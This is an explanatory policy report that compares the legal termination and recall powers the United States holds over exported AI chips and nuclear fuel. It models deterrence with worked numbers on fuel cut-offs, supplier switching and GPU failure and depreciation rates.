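# Credibility of termination and recall rights for exported AI chips compared with nuclear fuel

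## What termination and recall rights are, and when a threat to use them is credible

Exporting states can keep termination and recall rights over sensitive goods they sell abroad. A termination right lets the exporter end an agreement, along with further deliveries and cooperation under it. A recall right, or right of return, gives the exporter a legal claim to the return of goods already delivered. Both are a normal part of nuclear trade, because the reactors and fuel that make electricity can also bring a country closer to a bomb.

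An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States has progressively widened its export controls on these chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep them from Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology.

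Suppliers of nuclear fuel and AI chips both export something powerful to countries they do not control, and want to keep some hold on it afterwards. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, but a chip keeps working after the exporter stops sending new ones. An exporter that cares about what a partner does with its installed base (the chips or fuel already in the partner's hands) therefore has more reason to want chips back than fuel, and less reason to expect that stopping chip deliveries will be enough.

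### Four separate powers

If a partner breaks its promises, an exporter can stop future deliveries, revoke permissions already granted, withdraw servicing and software from equipment the partner already runs, and demand delivered items back. People who speak of "termination" tend not to distinguish these four actions.

The simplest measure is a supply cut-off, in which the exporter stops future deliveries, since the exporter need only decline to act. Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a country must have a cooperation agreement, known as a Section 123 agreement, before it can receive significant nuclear exports such as reactors and reactor fuel. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, explain that such an agreement authorises cooperation but does not guarantee it. Each export of nuclear material still needs its own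 licence or other authorisation, so Washington can refuse a shipment without ending the agreement.

Revoking a permission can block goods that have not yet been delivered, such as licensed chips that the maker has not shipped. It can also restrict what the partner does with goods it already holds. A partner needs American consent before it reprocesses US-supplied fuel (chemically separates out the plutonium) or passes the fuel to a third country. The United States has sometimes given that consent decades in advance. Kerr and Nikitin describe the 30-year advance consent of 1988 that let Japan send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing.

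Withdrawing servicing and software affects equipment in daily use. American firms need authorisation from the Energy Department to supply many kinds of nuclear technical help, including training, operating information and know-how for making fuel. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that controls on the most advanced chips also cover associated software and technology. An exporter can therefore refuse to support a machine without claiming any right to the machine itself.

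An exporter can refuse a shipment, revoke a licence or end a service contract from its own territory. But it can recall goods only with the partner's cooperation or by force.

At least on paper, a partner's duties over what it has received continue after an agreement ends. Section 123 requires each partner to guarantee that safeguards will continue on transferred material and equipment for as long as it controls them, even if either side terminates or suspends the agreement. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

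### The right of return in nuclear law

Section 123a, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, lists nine requirements for an agreement, and the fourth is the right of return. It obliges American negotiators to obtain a stipulation that the United States may require the return of any nuclear material and equipment transferred under the agreement, and of any special nuclear material (mainly plutonium or enriched uranium) that the partner produces by using them. A reactor that burns uranium creates plutonium as it runs, so the American claim extends to plutonium in the spent fuel, even though the United States never supplied that plutonium. Because the text covers equipment as well as material, the claim also includes plutonium bred from another country's uranium in an American-supplied reactor.

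Under the paragraph, the partner triggers the right only if it "detonates a nuclear explosive device" or "terminates or abrogates an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards".

Some summaries depart from the statutory wording. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* describes the right as arising when a partner detonates a device "using nuclear material produced" or "violates" an IAEA safeguards agreement. The statute applies wherever the material in the device came from, so a test with wholly home-made plutonium would also count. Its safeguards condition is met only when a partner ends the agreement, which is a much higher bar than violating it. A government that hides uranium from inspectors, or turns them away from a site, has violated its agreement but may still be a party to it, in which case the statutory wording would give the United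 States no right to demand its fuel back. Kerr and Nikitin word the trigger as the statute does.

The confusion may come from Section 129, a neighbouring provision that lists more triggers for ending exports. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the United States must stop nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state once the President determines that the state has tested a device, ended its safeguards, materially violated a safeguards agreement, or engaged in activities of direct significance for making a bomb without sufficient progress towards stopping them. Exports must also stop to any country that the President finds has materially violated its cooperation agreement with the United States or helped a non-nuclear-weapon state towards nuclear explosives. Congress therefore set a much lower threshold for ending exports than for recall. Section 123 sets only the minimum recall right, so a negotiator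 who wants a violation alone to justify recall must write that into the agreement.

That minimum does not apply to every agreement. Congress did not require the stipulation in agreements on military cooperation or in agreements with nuclear-weapon states, which among current partners include China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The President may also exempt a proposed agreement from any of the nine requirements if insisting on it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it, whereas an ordinary one takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force was exempted this way, though Congress separately exempted cooperation with India from some of the Act's requirements in 2006.

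The return clause is nonetheless common. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 agreements in force, most of them with states to which the requirement applies. The paragraph sets no deadline or price for a return and does not specify who would transport the material. It also gives the United States a right that it has no duty to use.

### What US law gives for AI chips

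The American powers over chips are broad up to the moment of delivery and thin afterwards.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export or re-export licence "in whole or in part, without notice", under section 750.8 of the regulations (BIS, *Revocation or suspension of licenses*). When BIS (2011) amended the section, it explained that it can use this power even if nobody has broken the regulations or is about to, including to prevent licensed transactions in which the United States later acquires an interest, such as a foreign policy interest. Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without an individual licence, are equally open to withdrawal, according to *Protective administrative measures* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules.

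Under section 750.8, BIS may also order the return of a shipment already under way, or its unloading at any port of call, if it finds this necessary. Section 758.8, *Return or unloading of cargo*, lets officials of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement order "any carrier" to hand a shipment over for inspection, send it back to the United States, or unload it and place it in custody under bond. Carriers include connecting carriers and anyone else in possession of the ship, aircraft or vehicle, in the United States or abroad. The power also applies to transfers within a foreign country, so on its face it covers a truck carrying a rack of chips from a Gulf airport to a data centre.

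The order goes to carriers, so it does not cover chips that the buyer has already unloaded at the data centre. Neither section mentions goods that have arrived. If a partner later moved its chips by road to another site, section 758.8 might briefly apply to them again, but this would be a weak recall right.

Licences can carry conditions. According to BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a licence authorises only the items, end uses and parties described in the application, and the applicant must tell the other parties about the conditions that apply to them. If the applicant obtained the licence by a false statement, BIS treats it as void from the day of issue. The original export then becomes unlawful retroactively and those responsible are exposed to penalties, but the provision does not require anyone to return the chips.

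Whether there is a licence to revoke depends on the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, such as D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Until late 2026 about 40 countries needed a licence for advanced AI chips, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies gained licence-free access to AI chips, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). In November BIS added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries that need licences. Licence-free access weakens one of the four powers without removing it, because BIS has no individual licence to revoke but can still stop a sale by changing the rule or the list of approved companies.

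A particular licence or government-to-government deal could require the return of chips after a breach. Nothing in the regulations forbids BIS from attaching such a condition, but no chip licence or intergovernmental chip agreement with a return clause is public. A secret clause could exist, because BIS does not ordinarily publish individual licences and governments sometimes put sensitive terms in side letters. The proposed US–Saudi nuclear agreement, which went to Congress in August 2026, has two confidential side letters (Arms Control Association, 2026). Still, a secret clause could deter only the partner that signed it, and an analyst should treat chip recall as a power that the United States has not publicly claimed.

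The November rule is consistent with this. It requires new authorisation when the operator of chips already installed abroad turns them over to certain large-scale uses by Chinese and other restricted companies. But Morrison Foerster quote the sanction for data centres that continue such existing services without a licence as "future export restrictions".

### When a threat to use these powers is credible

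A legal power deters a partner only if the partner expects the exporter to use it and would suffer enough from the result. A threat to use it is credible when the exporter is able and willing to carry it out and the partner believes so.

The partner's side is a comparison of expected loss with gain. Let *p* be the probability, as the partner judges it, that the exporter will use the power after a breach. Let *L* be the partner's loss if that happens, and *G* its gain from the breach. The threat deters if

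*p* × *L* > *G*.

In an invented example, the partner would gain $2 billion from a breach and lose $10 billion if its supply were cut off. The threat of a cut-off works if the partner puts the chance of one above 20 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is only $1 billion, less than the gain from the breach, so even a large potential loss can fail to deter.

The exporter's incentives determine most of *p*. An exporter will act only if acting harms it less than tolerating the breach. Acting loses sales, angers the partner, and may drive it permanently to a rival supplier. Tolerating the breach means living with the harm it does and showing other partners that they can break promises without consequence. A well-informed partner can make this comparison as easily as the exporter can. If tolerance is better for the exporter, *p* falls towards zero and the size of *L* stops mattering.

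A lighter threat can therefore work better than a heavier one. Suppose the exporter is unlikely to cut the partner off completely, so that *p* is 0.15 and the expected loss is $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain. A partial cut-off that costs the partner $4 billion, and that the exporter would impose six times in ten, has an expected loss of $2.4 billion, which is more than the gain.

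The law can change the exporter's incentives as well as the partner's. Under Section 129, a President who has found a material violation must stop nuclear exports or send Congress a determination that stopping them would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to object by joint resolution. The President can avoid this process by never making the finding, but once the finding exists, tolerating the violation becomes politically harder. Section 750.8 contains nothing comparable. BIS may revoke a chip licence for almost any reason but is never required to, so it can easily leave the power unused.

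A power to revoke without notice or fault is convenient for the exporter, but it can also weaken deterrence. The formula above assumes that a partner which keeps its promises is safe. If the exporter might cut off supply anyway for its own foreign policy reasons, the partner has less reason to comply. Let *q* be the chance that a compliant partner loses its supply. Only the extra risk from a breach deters, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*. With *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.35 and the same $10 billion loss, the expected penalty for breach drops from $5 billion to $1.5 billion, and the partner that stands to gain $2 billion will cheat.

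Any sanction requires the exporter to discover the breach and decide to act, but for recall *p* also includes the chance that the goods come back. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, the chance of a decision to act is 0.4 and the chance of return is 0.25, the partner faces a 5 per cent risk of losing the goods. A cut-off that the exporter imposes at home does not need the last step, so the partner faces a 20 per cent risk of being cut off.

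### Three competing answers and a running case

Analysts could draw quite different conclusions from these conditions. One is that recall rights matter, because only recall would take away the installed base, which for chips is all the computing power the partner has today. A recall right may be useful even if the exporter seldom enforces it, because a partner that refuses a lawful demand is openly in breach, which makes it easier for the exporter to use its other powers. This view depends on how likely the goods are to come back, or on how much a refusal would change.

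Another view is that the exporter's real leverage comes from ending supply, because it can do so alone and the partner will eventually need more. The disagreement is over how long the partner can wait. If it can wait for years without much harm, *L* is small or distant, and a government that expects to leave office before the loss arrives may give it little weight.

Sceptics argue that neither power is dependable, because partners find other suppliers or build up stocks, and exporters overlook breaches to protect sales and alliances. On this view, the weak term is usually *p*, and better-drafted clauses will not fix it.

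Two hypothetical partners let us compare these answers in numbers. The chip partner has 100,000 AI chips installed and orders 50,000 more each year. The fuel partner has two 1-gigawatt reactors and refuels each every 18 months. Each refuelling uses a batch of fresh fuel called a reload, usually about a third of the core, and the partner keeps one spare reload per reactor. The two cores hold roughly six reloads, and the spares bring the total to eight. Both countries buy from the United States. The chip partner needs licences, and the fuel partner has no nuclear weapons and has signed an ordinary Section 123 agreement.

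| Power | Chip partner | Fuel partner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future deliveries | 50,000 chips a year | Four reloads every three years |
| Revoke permissions | Licensed chips not yet delivered, including those in transit | Consents to reprocess fuel or pass it on |
| Withdraw servicing and software | Support for 100,000 installed chips | Technical help for two reactors |
| Demand items back | 100,000 chips, with no published legal right | Eight reloads' worth of fuel, plus spent fuel and its plutonium, after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards |

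A serious breach can stop short of a rupture. For example, the chip partner might rent computing power to a company that its licences exclude, and the fuel partner might bar inspectors from one site but stay in its safeguards agreement. BIS can stop all of the next 50,000 chips but has no publicly known claim on the 100,000 already running. The President can find that the fuel partner committed a material violation, and must then end exports or justify a waiver to Congress. Section 123a(4) gives the United States no claim to the eight reloads, because the partner has neither tested a device nor left its safeguards agreement. For both partners, the most readily available sanction is to cut off supply. After two years, the chip partner would have 100,000 chips instead of the planned 200,000, leaving aside any that it retires. The fuel partner would lose nothing until its spare reloads ran out,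 and then its reactors would begin to shut down.

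## What a reactor operator loses when fuel deliveries stop

A reactor uses up its fuel, so an exporter doesn't need to do anything beyond stopping deliveries. The operator's loss depends on how long its remaining fuel lasts and how soon it can get more from another supplier.

### From uranium ore to the reactor core

Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills process it into a concentrated oxide, U3O8. Conversion plants turn the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, from the natural 0.711 per cent to a little over 4 per cent. Fabricators press the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, seal the pellets in metal tubes and bundle the tubes into assemblies.

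Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. They need 16 to 20 tonnes of new fuel a year per gigawatt of capacity, according to *Nuclear Fuel and its Fabrication*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. At 18 tonnes a year, each reactor in the running case needs a 27-tonne reload every 18 months.

A tonne of fuel requires much more than a tonne of natural uranium. If *e* is the percentage of uranium-235 in the fuel, *n* the percentage in natural uranium and *w* the percentage left in the waste, then

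natural uranium per tonne of fuel = (*e* − *w*) / (*n* − *w*).

The fuel that EU utilities ordered in 2025 averaged 4.05 per cent uranium-235, with 0.20 per cent left in the waste, so each tonne requires about 7.5 tonnes of natural uranium. The *Market Observatory* of the Euratom Supply Agency, the EU body that oversees nuclear fuel supply, lists deliveries that year of 1,863 tonnes of enriched uranium made from 14,139 tonnes of natural uranium, a ratio of 7.6 to one. Enrichment is sold in separative work units (SWU), and those deliveries took about 6,500 SWU per tonne. At these rates, a 1-gigawatt reactor needs roughly 137 tonnes of natural uranium and 117,000 SWU a year.

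Conversion, enrichment and fabrication usually take some months each, with transport and queues in between. S&P Global (2022) put the whole process from mine to finished assembly at more than a year. A partner that loses its supplier must rely on existing plants, because new capacity takes much longer to build. A new uranium mine can take 8 to 10 years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Materials and Fuel Cycle Services*. Urenco plans to start building an extension to its American enrichment plant in 2029, produce the extension's first enriched uranium in 2032 and reach full output in 2036, Power Magazine reports.

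Reactor operators usually buy uranium concentrate from miners and then sign separate agreements for conversion, enrichment and fabrication (Kidd 2010). An exporter that controls any one of these steps can interrupt the whole supply chain if nobody else will sell that step to the partner.

### How long the fuel lasts

Without a new reload, the chain reaction eventually cannot continue, because the uranium-235 has run low and the by-products of fission absorb too many neutrons. If *m* is the number of months since a reactor in the running case last refuelled, then after a cut-off it can run for

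(18 − *m*) + 18 = 36 − *m* months.

An operator with one spare reload has the rest of the present cycle plus one more cycle. If cycles last 18 months, a cut-off just after a refuelling leaves 36 months, and one just before a refuelling leaves 18. These figures include refuelling shutdowns. At the Czech plant Temelín, an 18-month cycle consists of 16 months of generation and about two of shutdown, according to iDNES.cz's *Ruské palivo v Temelíně končí. Do reaktoru zavezou nové od Westinghouse*.

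The operator can run the reactor at reduced power to make its fuel last longer, but it would have to buy more electricity elsewhere. The spent fuel and the plutonium in it stay in the partner's storage pools after a cut-off unless the exporter can get them back.

### What the lost electricity would cost

A 1-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. At the running case's assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour for replacement power, the partner pays about $550 million a year for each reactor it has to shut down.

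The operator would save the cost of fuel, which is small by comparison. The EIA, the US Energy Department's statistical agency, gives average prices of $58.46 per pound of U3O8 and $108.70 per SWU in its *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). At those prices, a year's uranium costs about $21 million per reactor and its enrichment about $13 million. Conversion and fabrication bring the total to perhaps $45 million. The net loss is about $500 million a year per reactor, or $1 billion for the fuel partner's two reactors.

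The net loss per reactor rises from about $270 million at an electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour to about $900 million at $120. Daniel Beneš, head of the Czech utility ČEZ, told iDNES.cz that nearly 3 TWh of extra yearly output would be worth single-digit billions of crowns. That implies a price of about $15 to $140 per megawatt-hour, so it supports only the order of magnitude of these estimates. A small country that could not import enough power would lose more than any market price suggests. Temelín and the other Czech nuclear plant, Dukovany, generate about 40 per cent of the country's electricity, according to *Tšehhi tuumajaam alustas Vene kütusest järk-järgulist loobumist*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR.

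The exporter has leverage because going without fuel costs the partner far more than buying it. Withholding $13 million of enrichment a year can cost the partner $500 million, but only if the partner cannot buy the enrichment elsewhere.

### The American hold on enrichment, and its decline

In the 1960s and early 1970s, a country outside the communist bloc that wanted enriched uranium for power reactors had almost no alternative to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had large enrichment plants left over from the weapons programme. Britain and France had small plants, but the American share of the export market was close to 100 per cent. American companies also sold the light-water reactors that needed the enriched uranium, so a country that bought one was likely to depend on American enrichment for decades.

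Long-term contracts tied customers even more closely to the Commission. From 1973 it required new customers to commit to fixed quantities years before the first delivery. In 1974 it stopped accepting orders because existing contracts had filled its capacity, which showed foreign utilities how vulnerable they were. The later dispute over fuel for India's Tarapur reactors added to their distrust.

Other countries were already developing competing enrichment services. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to build enrichment plants together through the company that became Urenco. The Soviet Union was selling enrichment to Western utilities by the mid-1970s, and the French-led consortium Eurodif opened its plant in 1979. By 2022 Russia supplied about 40 per cent of the world's enrichment, according to S&P Global.

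The EU figures do not list American enrichment separately, but its share cannot exceed the combined share of all suppliers outside the EU and Russia. The 2023 figures come from the Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| Buyers | Period | From the United States | From Russia | From others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importers outside the communist bloc | About 1970 | Almost all | None | Very little |
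| EU utilities | 2023 | At most 7% | 38% | 55% from EU plants |
| EU utilities | 2025 | At most 5% | 23% | 73% from EU plants |
| US reactor operators | 2025 | 23% | 26% | 18% France, 14% UK, 8% Netherlands |

The United States no longer makes most of the enriched uranium its reactors use. Its main commercial plant belongs to Urenco, a European-owned company, and supplies about a third of American demand. The US government can still refuse to license exports from that plant, but few foreign customers depend on the plant.

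Buyers can also move quickly, as they did between 2023 and 2025. EU plants increased their deliveries to EU utilities by about a third in one year, from 6.7 million SWU in 2024 to 8.8 million in 2025. The increase was about nine times what the fuel partner's two reactors need annually. Some of it probably came from contracts that utilities signed soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a buyer with no contract in place might wait longer.

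Switching suppliers under pressure is expensive, but it costs far less than a shutdown. Conversion and enrichment prices almost tripled between February 2022 and December 2023, according to an EU document on EU Monitor. If the enrichment price in the running example tripled, the operator would pay about $25 million more per reactor each year, a twentieth of what it would lose by shutting the reactor down.

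### Fuel made for one type of reactor

Uranium from one mine or enricher can replace uranium from another, but a finished assembly fits only the type of reactor its maker designed it for. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, all the assemblies in the core must have substantially the same design. Boiling-water reactors can run on a mixture of designs, which gives their operators more choice. Most fabricators also build reactors, or belong to companies that do, and they usually supply the first core and early reloads for those reactors.

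Operators of Western-designed reactors now depend only modestly on any single fuel fabricator. The World Nuclear Association reports that world fabrication capacity for light-water fuel is about 14,900 tonnes a year, against demand of about 7,000 tonnes. Most EU utilities can buy from at least two fabricators. After the Swedish utility Vattenfall suspended Russian fuel deliveries in February 2022, it contracted Westinghouse and France's Framatome to supply its reactors from 2024.

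Operators of VVERs, the Russian pressurised-water design, had fewer options. VVER fuel assemblies are hexagonal, while Western ones are square, and for many years only Russia's TVEL made them. Westinghouse now makes them at Västerås in Sweden. Ukraine began buying from Westinghouse years before the invasion and has taken all its VVER fuel from Västerås since 2022. By the end of 2025 every EU operator of VVERs had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

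Operators signed contracts long before they received working fuel. The table combines an April progress report from Westinghouse (2026), which naturally presents its own product favorably, with later news from Temelín.

| Country and plant | Progress with Westinghouse fuel |
|---|---|
| Ukraine, nine reactors | Sole supplier since 2022; no other fuel in any core as of 2028 |
| Finland, Loviisa 2 | Fuel delivered in 2024 and now in use |
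| Bulgaria, Kozloduy 5 | First load in spring 2024; half the core by April 2026 |
| Czech Republic, Temelín 1 | First load in autumn 2026; whole core in 2029 or 2030 |
| Slovakia, Mochovce 1 and 2 | Licensing under way in April 2026 |
| Hungary, Paks 1 to 4 | Licensing begun; first reload planned for 2028 |

Temelín has the best-documented timetable for switching fuel suppliers. ČEZ signed the contract with Westinghouse in June 2022 and received the first reload in 2025, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *"Уестингхаус" достави първото свежо гориво за реактори в две АЕЦ в Чехия* (2025). The Czech regulator approved the fuel in August 2026. By the end of November, 53 months after signing the contract, ČEZ had loaded 66 Westinghouse assemblies into a core that holds 163.

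The approval of Westinghouse fuel at Temelín followed more than eight years of analysis and tests, including trial assemblies that ran in the reactor from 2019 to 2022, so much of the preparation came before the contract. The plant had used an earlier Westinghouse design from 2000 to 2010, before TVEL won a tender to supply it, but it still needed a new round of licensing.

Operators replace only part of the core at each refuelling, so a full change of supplier takes several cycles. To keep generating, an operator facing a cut-off needs only the first replacement reload to arrive in time, and can replace the rest of the core later. But that reload has to work beside the old supplier's part-used assemblies, which is one reason the testing takes so long.

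These cases are limited evidence about cut-offs because the European operators chose to leave a supplier that was still willing to deliver. Russia still provided 23 per cent of EU utilities' enrichment in 2025, and ČEZ could take its time because Russian fuel was available throughout. A country whose reactors were about to close for lack of fuel might persuade its regulator to accept fewer tests, or it might find that nobody had started designing replacement fuel for them.

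### Stocks and the size of the threat

European utilities have responded to the risk by buying more uranium than they use. At the end of 2025 they owned the equivalent of 42,522 tonnes of natural uranium, up from 39,898 tonnes a year earlier. They need an average of 11,835 tonnes a year. The Euratom Supply Agency calculates that the stock is enough for more than three reloads per reactor on average, and that every utility has enough for at least one. American operators held 118 million pounds of U3O8 equivalent at the end of 2025, almost three times what they loaded that year.

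These totals cover uranium at every stage, from concentrate to finished assemblies, and some of it is at plants abroad. A utility with enough natural uranium for three reloads can't turn it into fuel without an enricher. To judge how long a particular partner could hold out, an analyst needs to know how much of its stock is finished fuel stored at its own reactors.

The fuel partner has one finished reload per reactor. Its loss from a cut-off depends on how long after the last delivery replacement fuel enters the core. In the table below, 18 and 36 months are assumed waits, 53 months is the time from contract to loading at Temelín, and 96 months is the wait if the analysis and tests start from scratch. The average loss assumes that the cut-off is equally likely at any point in the fuel cycle.

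| Time until replacement fuel is in the core | Shutdown of each reactor | Average loss for both reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | None | None |
| 36 months | 0 to 18 months | $0.75 billion |
| 53 months | 17 to 35 months | $2.2 billion |
| 96 months | 60 to 78 months | $5.8 billion |
| Never | Permanent | $1 billion a year |

Around 1970, when nobody else could sell it enriched uranium, the partner would have been in the bottom row. Today, if its reactors are a common Western design and other suppliers agree to sell, it is probably in one of the top two rows.

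These sums can replace the $10 billion loss assumed earlier in the test for deterrence, *p* × *L* > *G*. Suppose again that the partner would gain $2 billion from a breach. A loss of $0.75 billion would not deter it even if the cut-off were certain. A loss of $2.2 billion would deter it only if it put the chance of a cut-off above nine in ten. With a loss of $5.8 billion, a chance of a little over one in three would be enough. The $10 billion loss, for which a 20 per cent chance was enough, would require both reactors to stay shut for ten years.

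The partner can also reduce the loss by stockpiling fuel in advance. A finished reload costs about $70 million at 2025 prices. Two extra reloads for each reactor would cost $280 million in all and let the reactors run for 54 to 72 months after a cut-off, longer than the 53-month wait. The average loss in the 96-month case would fall from $5.8 billion to about $2.8 billion. An exporter that wants to keep its leverage has reason to monitor the partner's orders of finished fuel and limit deliveries to what the reactors will soon use.

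## How fast installed AI chips lose value

The chip partner does not need a stockpile like the fuel partner's spare reloads, because its 100,000 chips would keep working after a cut-off. The exporter's leverage would depend on how quickly those chips lost their value.

Installed AI chips could stop mattering because they break, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, or because the rest of the world adds so much computing power that 100,000 chips become a trivial share of the total. These processes run at very different speeds, and people who disagree about "the life of a chip" often mean different ones.

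### How often chips break

Operators of large clusters publish much more about interruptions than about chips that fail permanently. Training a large model spreads one job over thousands of GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) that constantly exchange results, so one fault can halt the whole job. Most of these faults leave the GPU usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming interrupted training, separates failures after which the job can restart on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software resolved 73 per cent of failures.

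*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Each server holds eight GPUs, so if every failure had destroyed one GPU, the larger cluster would have lost 30 per cent of its GPUs a year and the smaller one 11 per cent. The true losses must have been much smaller, because the count includes faults in network links, file systems and drivers. The larger cluster also replaced GPUs about three times as often as the smaller one, possibly because its jobs worked them harder.

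A later training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Faults in the GPUs themselves, mostly in their memory, caused a little under a third of the interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, about 3 per cent of the GPUs would be lost each year even if every such fault were permanent.

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting GPU failures, uses Titan's records for 19,319 GPUs. The first failure was a lost connection to the server for 1,127 of them and a memory error for 3,093, together 22 per cent of the GPUs. If every GPU had served for seven years, the failure rate would be about 3.5 per cent a year, but some served for less time, so the true rate was higher.

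Cooling made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and GPUs near the top failed more often. Software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the coolest part of the cabinets lasted three years (*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*). That implies a failure rate of at most 1.7 per cent a year.

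*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also relies on Titan but gives a much worse figure. It assumes that computing hardware depreciates at 30 per cent a year, because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed. At that rate, only about one GPU in eight would have lasted six years without failing. But nearly four-fifths of the GPUs in the *SSH-Net* data had no recorded failure, so the 2.8-year average probably covers only those that failed.

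Old chips can also keep working after they are resold. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, bought 128 used V100s, an Nvidia design from 2018, and ran them for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight needed replacement parts, only one of which was a GPU. The paper's failure rate of 6.25 per cent a year divides all eight parts by the 128 GPUs, while the rate for GPUs alone is 0.8 per cent. The researchers had stress-tested the GPUs and discarded the weak ones beforehand, and one failure is too few to establish a rate.

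| Fleet | Size and duration | What the rate counts | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research clusters, A100 | 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, 11 months | All failures that stopped large jobs | 30% and 11% |
| Meta training job | About 32,000 GPUs | GPU faults that interrupted training | About 3% |
| Titan | 19,319 GPUs, up to 7 years | First GPU failure of either kind | At least 3.5% |
| Second-hand V100s | 128 GPUs, 1 year | GPUs replaced | 0.8% |

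Newer chips may be less reliable. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because the H100 has more memory. Nobody has yet run H100s for as long as Titan's GPUs ran.

Breakdowns also take chips out of use temporarily. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied 1,168 GPUs in the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer over 855 days for *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). The GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, but the researchers projected that very large jobs would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to keep running through failures. A partner that could not buy spares would have to hold back 5,000 to 17,000 of its 100,000 chips.

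All these operators could get broken machines repaired. On IBM's Vela system, about 2 per cent of servers crashed each month over two years, and the vendor had to repair or replace most servers whose GPU boards failed, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). A partner without vendor support would lose chips faster than the table suggests.

### The claim that chips last one to three years

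News articles often state that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. If that were true, a partner country that imports AI chips would be in much the same position as one that imports nuclear fuel, and a cut-off would leave its data centres without working GPUs within one presidential term.

The claim that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most goes back to a single post on X by an anonymous investor account called Tech Fund, which quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anton Shilov reported the post for Tom's Hardware in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. He warned that he could not verify the source but found the claim plausible, because these chips draw 700 watts or more. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* repeated his report in October 2024, and BGR's *The Reason Why Data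 Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeated the quotation in 2026.

Goedecke believes the quotation came from a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions, which would reward them for sounding certain. In Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, Google said that the comments were inaccurate and that its experience with Nvidia GPUs matched industry standards. Google has an interest in denying the claim, and its statement gave no failure rate.

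Shilov's article also contains a calculation that undercuts its headline. Meta's published log of 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s attributes 148 interruptions to GPU faults and 72 to memory faults. At that pace there would be 1,487 such faults a year, equal to 9 per cent of the number of GPUs. Even if every fault meant a dead chip, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. If restarts cured 73 per cent of the faults, as in the study that *Leto* cites, the annual failure rate would be about 2.5 per cent.

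A reasonable range for *f*, the share of chips that fail for good each year, is therefore about 2 to 9 per cent. The 9 per cent figure is a cautious upper estimate for a partner that can still get repairs. A rate of 30 per cent is possible only with a serious problem, such as poor cooling or a complete loss of maintenance.

### What an old chip still earns

A chip can become a poor investment while it still works perfectly. Company accounts give one estimate of when this happens, because companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. Assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look larger.

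According to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020 and to five in 2022. Extending it again to six added about $3.2 billion to its operating income in 2024. Amazon has since returned to five years for at least some servers, while Meta has lengthened its own assumption. Google assumes six years. Among smaller companies that rent out GPUs, CoreWeave assumes six, Lambda five and Nebius four. These companies buy much the same chips but assume different lives for them, so their accounts can't establish a chip's useful life more precisely than to within a year or two.

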